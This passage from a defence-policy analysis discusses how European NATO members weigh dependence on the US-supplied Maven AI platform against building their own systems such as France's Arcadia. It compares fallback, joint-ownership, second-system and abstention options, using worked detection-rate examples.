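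RTVI, citing The Times, reported that Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the use of Maven, while France and Germany worried about dependence. Yet the Netherlands, which uses some Palantir software, also wants a European alternative within two years, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, a Reuters report from November 2026. A country can reasonably think that a system is the best available and still want to be able to leave it. In the same report, General Grynkewich said he had yet to find anything else that could combine such diverse data as flexibly.

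### Lin-Greenberg's warning, six years later

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg anticipated some of these quarrels in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. Lin-Greenberg expected countries with AI to carry more of the work and to resent those without it. Similarly, only a few allies had enough precision weapons for the Kosovo air war in 1999. Lin-Greenberg also thought AI would make interoperability harder because it needs large amounts of raw data, which reveal more about a country's sensors than finished reports do. If allies share data, an enemy could tamper with it on the least protected ally's network and cause errors in everyone's systems.

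Alliance decision-making would suffer because faster warfare leaves less time to negotiate and leaders would differ in how much they trusted AI. In a 2018 survey, 13% of people in Japan trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. Adversaries could also forge orders from commanders, or videos of leaders disparaging the alliance.

The prediction about interoperability has held up best. France and Palantir disagree about network standards, and Germany won't open its databases.

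The dispute over Maven, NATO's shared AI platform, is mainly between countries that control the system and countries that only use it. NATO shared the burden by buying one platform for all 32 members, so the poorer ones didn't have to build their own. The loudest complaints have come from France and Germany, which have strong technology industries and fear depending on another country's.

The Iran war is a weak test of the claim about speed. The United States and Israel allegedly failed to notify their Gulf partners when it began, according to the Atlantic Council. If so, the partners' problem was that nobody consulted them, which can happen at any speed.

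Washington's own decisions were enough to make allies doubt it in 2025 and 2026, without any forged videos. Having seen real suspensions, C's staff would readily believe a fake message that A had cut off their feed, and might abandon a working system. They should confirm any such message through a second channel.

### The case for European systems

In November 2026 the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026), an Estonian think tank, argued that European governments need to be able to use advanced AI models in defence without the United States. It wrote that allies had begun to agree on principles for responsible military AI, and that Europeans assumed the weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. It argued that the second Trump administration then discarded many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and put speed first. European governments put more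 weight on safety, transparency and accountability.

This divergence matters even if A is honest and never cuts anyone off. A could lower its standards and then truthfully report that a new model met them. The brief belongs to a series on making NATO more European, but the same three questions would apply to a European supplier as to an American one.

In July 2026, President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration on building a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with France's Arcadia system as the starting point (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). Less than two months later, German officials warned in internal notes obtained by Politico that Arcadia could replace a dependency on America with one on France (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*).

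### Four ways to limit the damage

C can use the shared system and rehearse working without it, own a system jointly with others, build a second system of its own, or abstain.

| Choice | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared system with a rehearsed fallback | C keeps the common picture and can carry on if access stops | Regular practice; no protection against flags that A withholds |
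| Joint ownership | C gets a say over tests, updates and access | Slow agreement; whoever owns the sensors can still withdraw them |
| Second national system | C gets an independent check and a system it controls | Money and experts; two maps that disagree |
| Abstention | A's errors and omissions can't mislead C directly | C loses the flags and the common picture |

A rehearsed fallback is usually the cheapest option. Suppose the shared detector finds 90% of launchers and one that country C built for itself would find 80%. If C loses the shared detector, analysts searching drone pictures by hand find 60% if they practise regularly and 30% if they don't. Judged only by launchers found, C should rely on its own detector only if more than a third of the launchers it will face appear while it is cut off from the shared one. If its analysts are out of practice, that threshold falls to a sixth.

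These are shares of launchers, not of days. A supplier may well withdraw during a dispute about an offensive, when there are the most launchers, so a cut-off for one week in twenty could cover far more than 5% of the launchers.

C needs a fallback in place before any cut-off. When Europe looked for a substitute for Starlink in March 2025, Ukraine had more than 40,000 terminals in use, and all of Europe's satellite capacity over the country would have fallen short of Starlink's, according to LiFO's *Μετά το «μπλόκο» της Starlink η Ευρώπη ψάχνει για εναλλακτικές στην Ουκρανία*. C should also rehearse partial losses, such as flags that arrive an hour late.

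**Joint ownership** gives C rights that a customer lacks, but the owners have to agree. France, Germany and Spain tried to build a fighter aircraft together, but the project collapsed in 2026 after years of quarrels between the French and German governments and their manufacturers, according to mitk.am's *Գերմանիան վախենում է, որ Ֆրանսիայի մրցակից Palantir-ը կարող է նոր կախվածություն ստեղծել* (2026). Software may be easier to share than an aircraft, but if a jointly owned detector depends on one member's satellites, that member can still disable it by withholding their data.

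A second, national system will probably be worse than the shared one at first. Germany wants a military data platform from 2027, and a person familiar with its shortlist told Reuters that the candidates could provide about 80% of what it needs within a year. France plans to have its Arcadia system ready for field use by mid-2027.

Even a weaker system can be valuable as a check. Suppose C's own detector flags 80% of launchers and one in nine other trucks, and its mistakes are independent of those of A's detector. Among the 1,000 trucks in A's test:

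| | Launchers | Other trucks | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors flag the truck | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| Only A's does | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Only C's does | 8 | 95 | 8% |

When both detectors flag a vehicle, the probability is above C's threshold of 90%, which a flag from A's detector alone never reaches. But if decoys fooled both detectors, so that C's also flagged 20 of the 45 ordinary trucks that A's flagged, the probability when both agree would be only 78%.

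The second detector can also help C check A's honesty. If A held back its flags on 20 launchers and 10 other trucks in the border district, about 20% of the trucks that only C's detector flagged would be launchers, instead of 8%. C could discover this by sending drones to a sample of those trucks. C would then know that something was wrong, but not whether A was hiding flags or A's detector had got worse.

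With its own system, C would share less of a common picture with its allies. The two maps would differ on 161 of the 1,000 trucks, and staffs that didn't exchange results would argue about them or, worse, not know that they disagreed. C's system therefore has to connect to the shared one. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, Germany's army chief, raised the same issue at a conference in November 2026, saying, "We always fight in alliances."

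**Abstention** makes sense when C can't test the system and a mistake would be grave. The system will still affect C, because A will go on striking trucks that the detector flags, possibly near C's troops, and C will have less warning of where A will strike.

C can decide how far to depend on A's system separately for each use. It might depend on the system for translation, where a cut-off would at worst slow its staff, and for sending out drones, as long as it rehearses the fallback. For strikes, it should want a check that A does not control, such as a second detector or a drone of its own.
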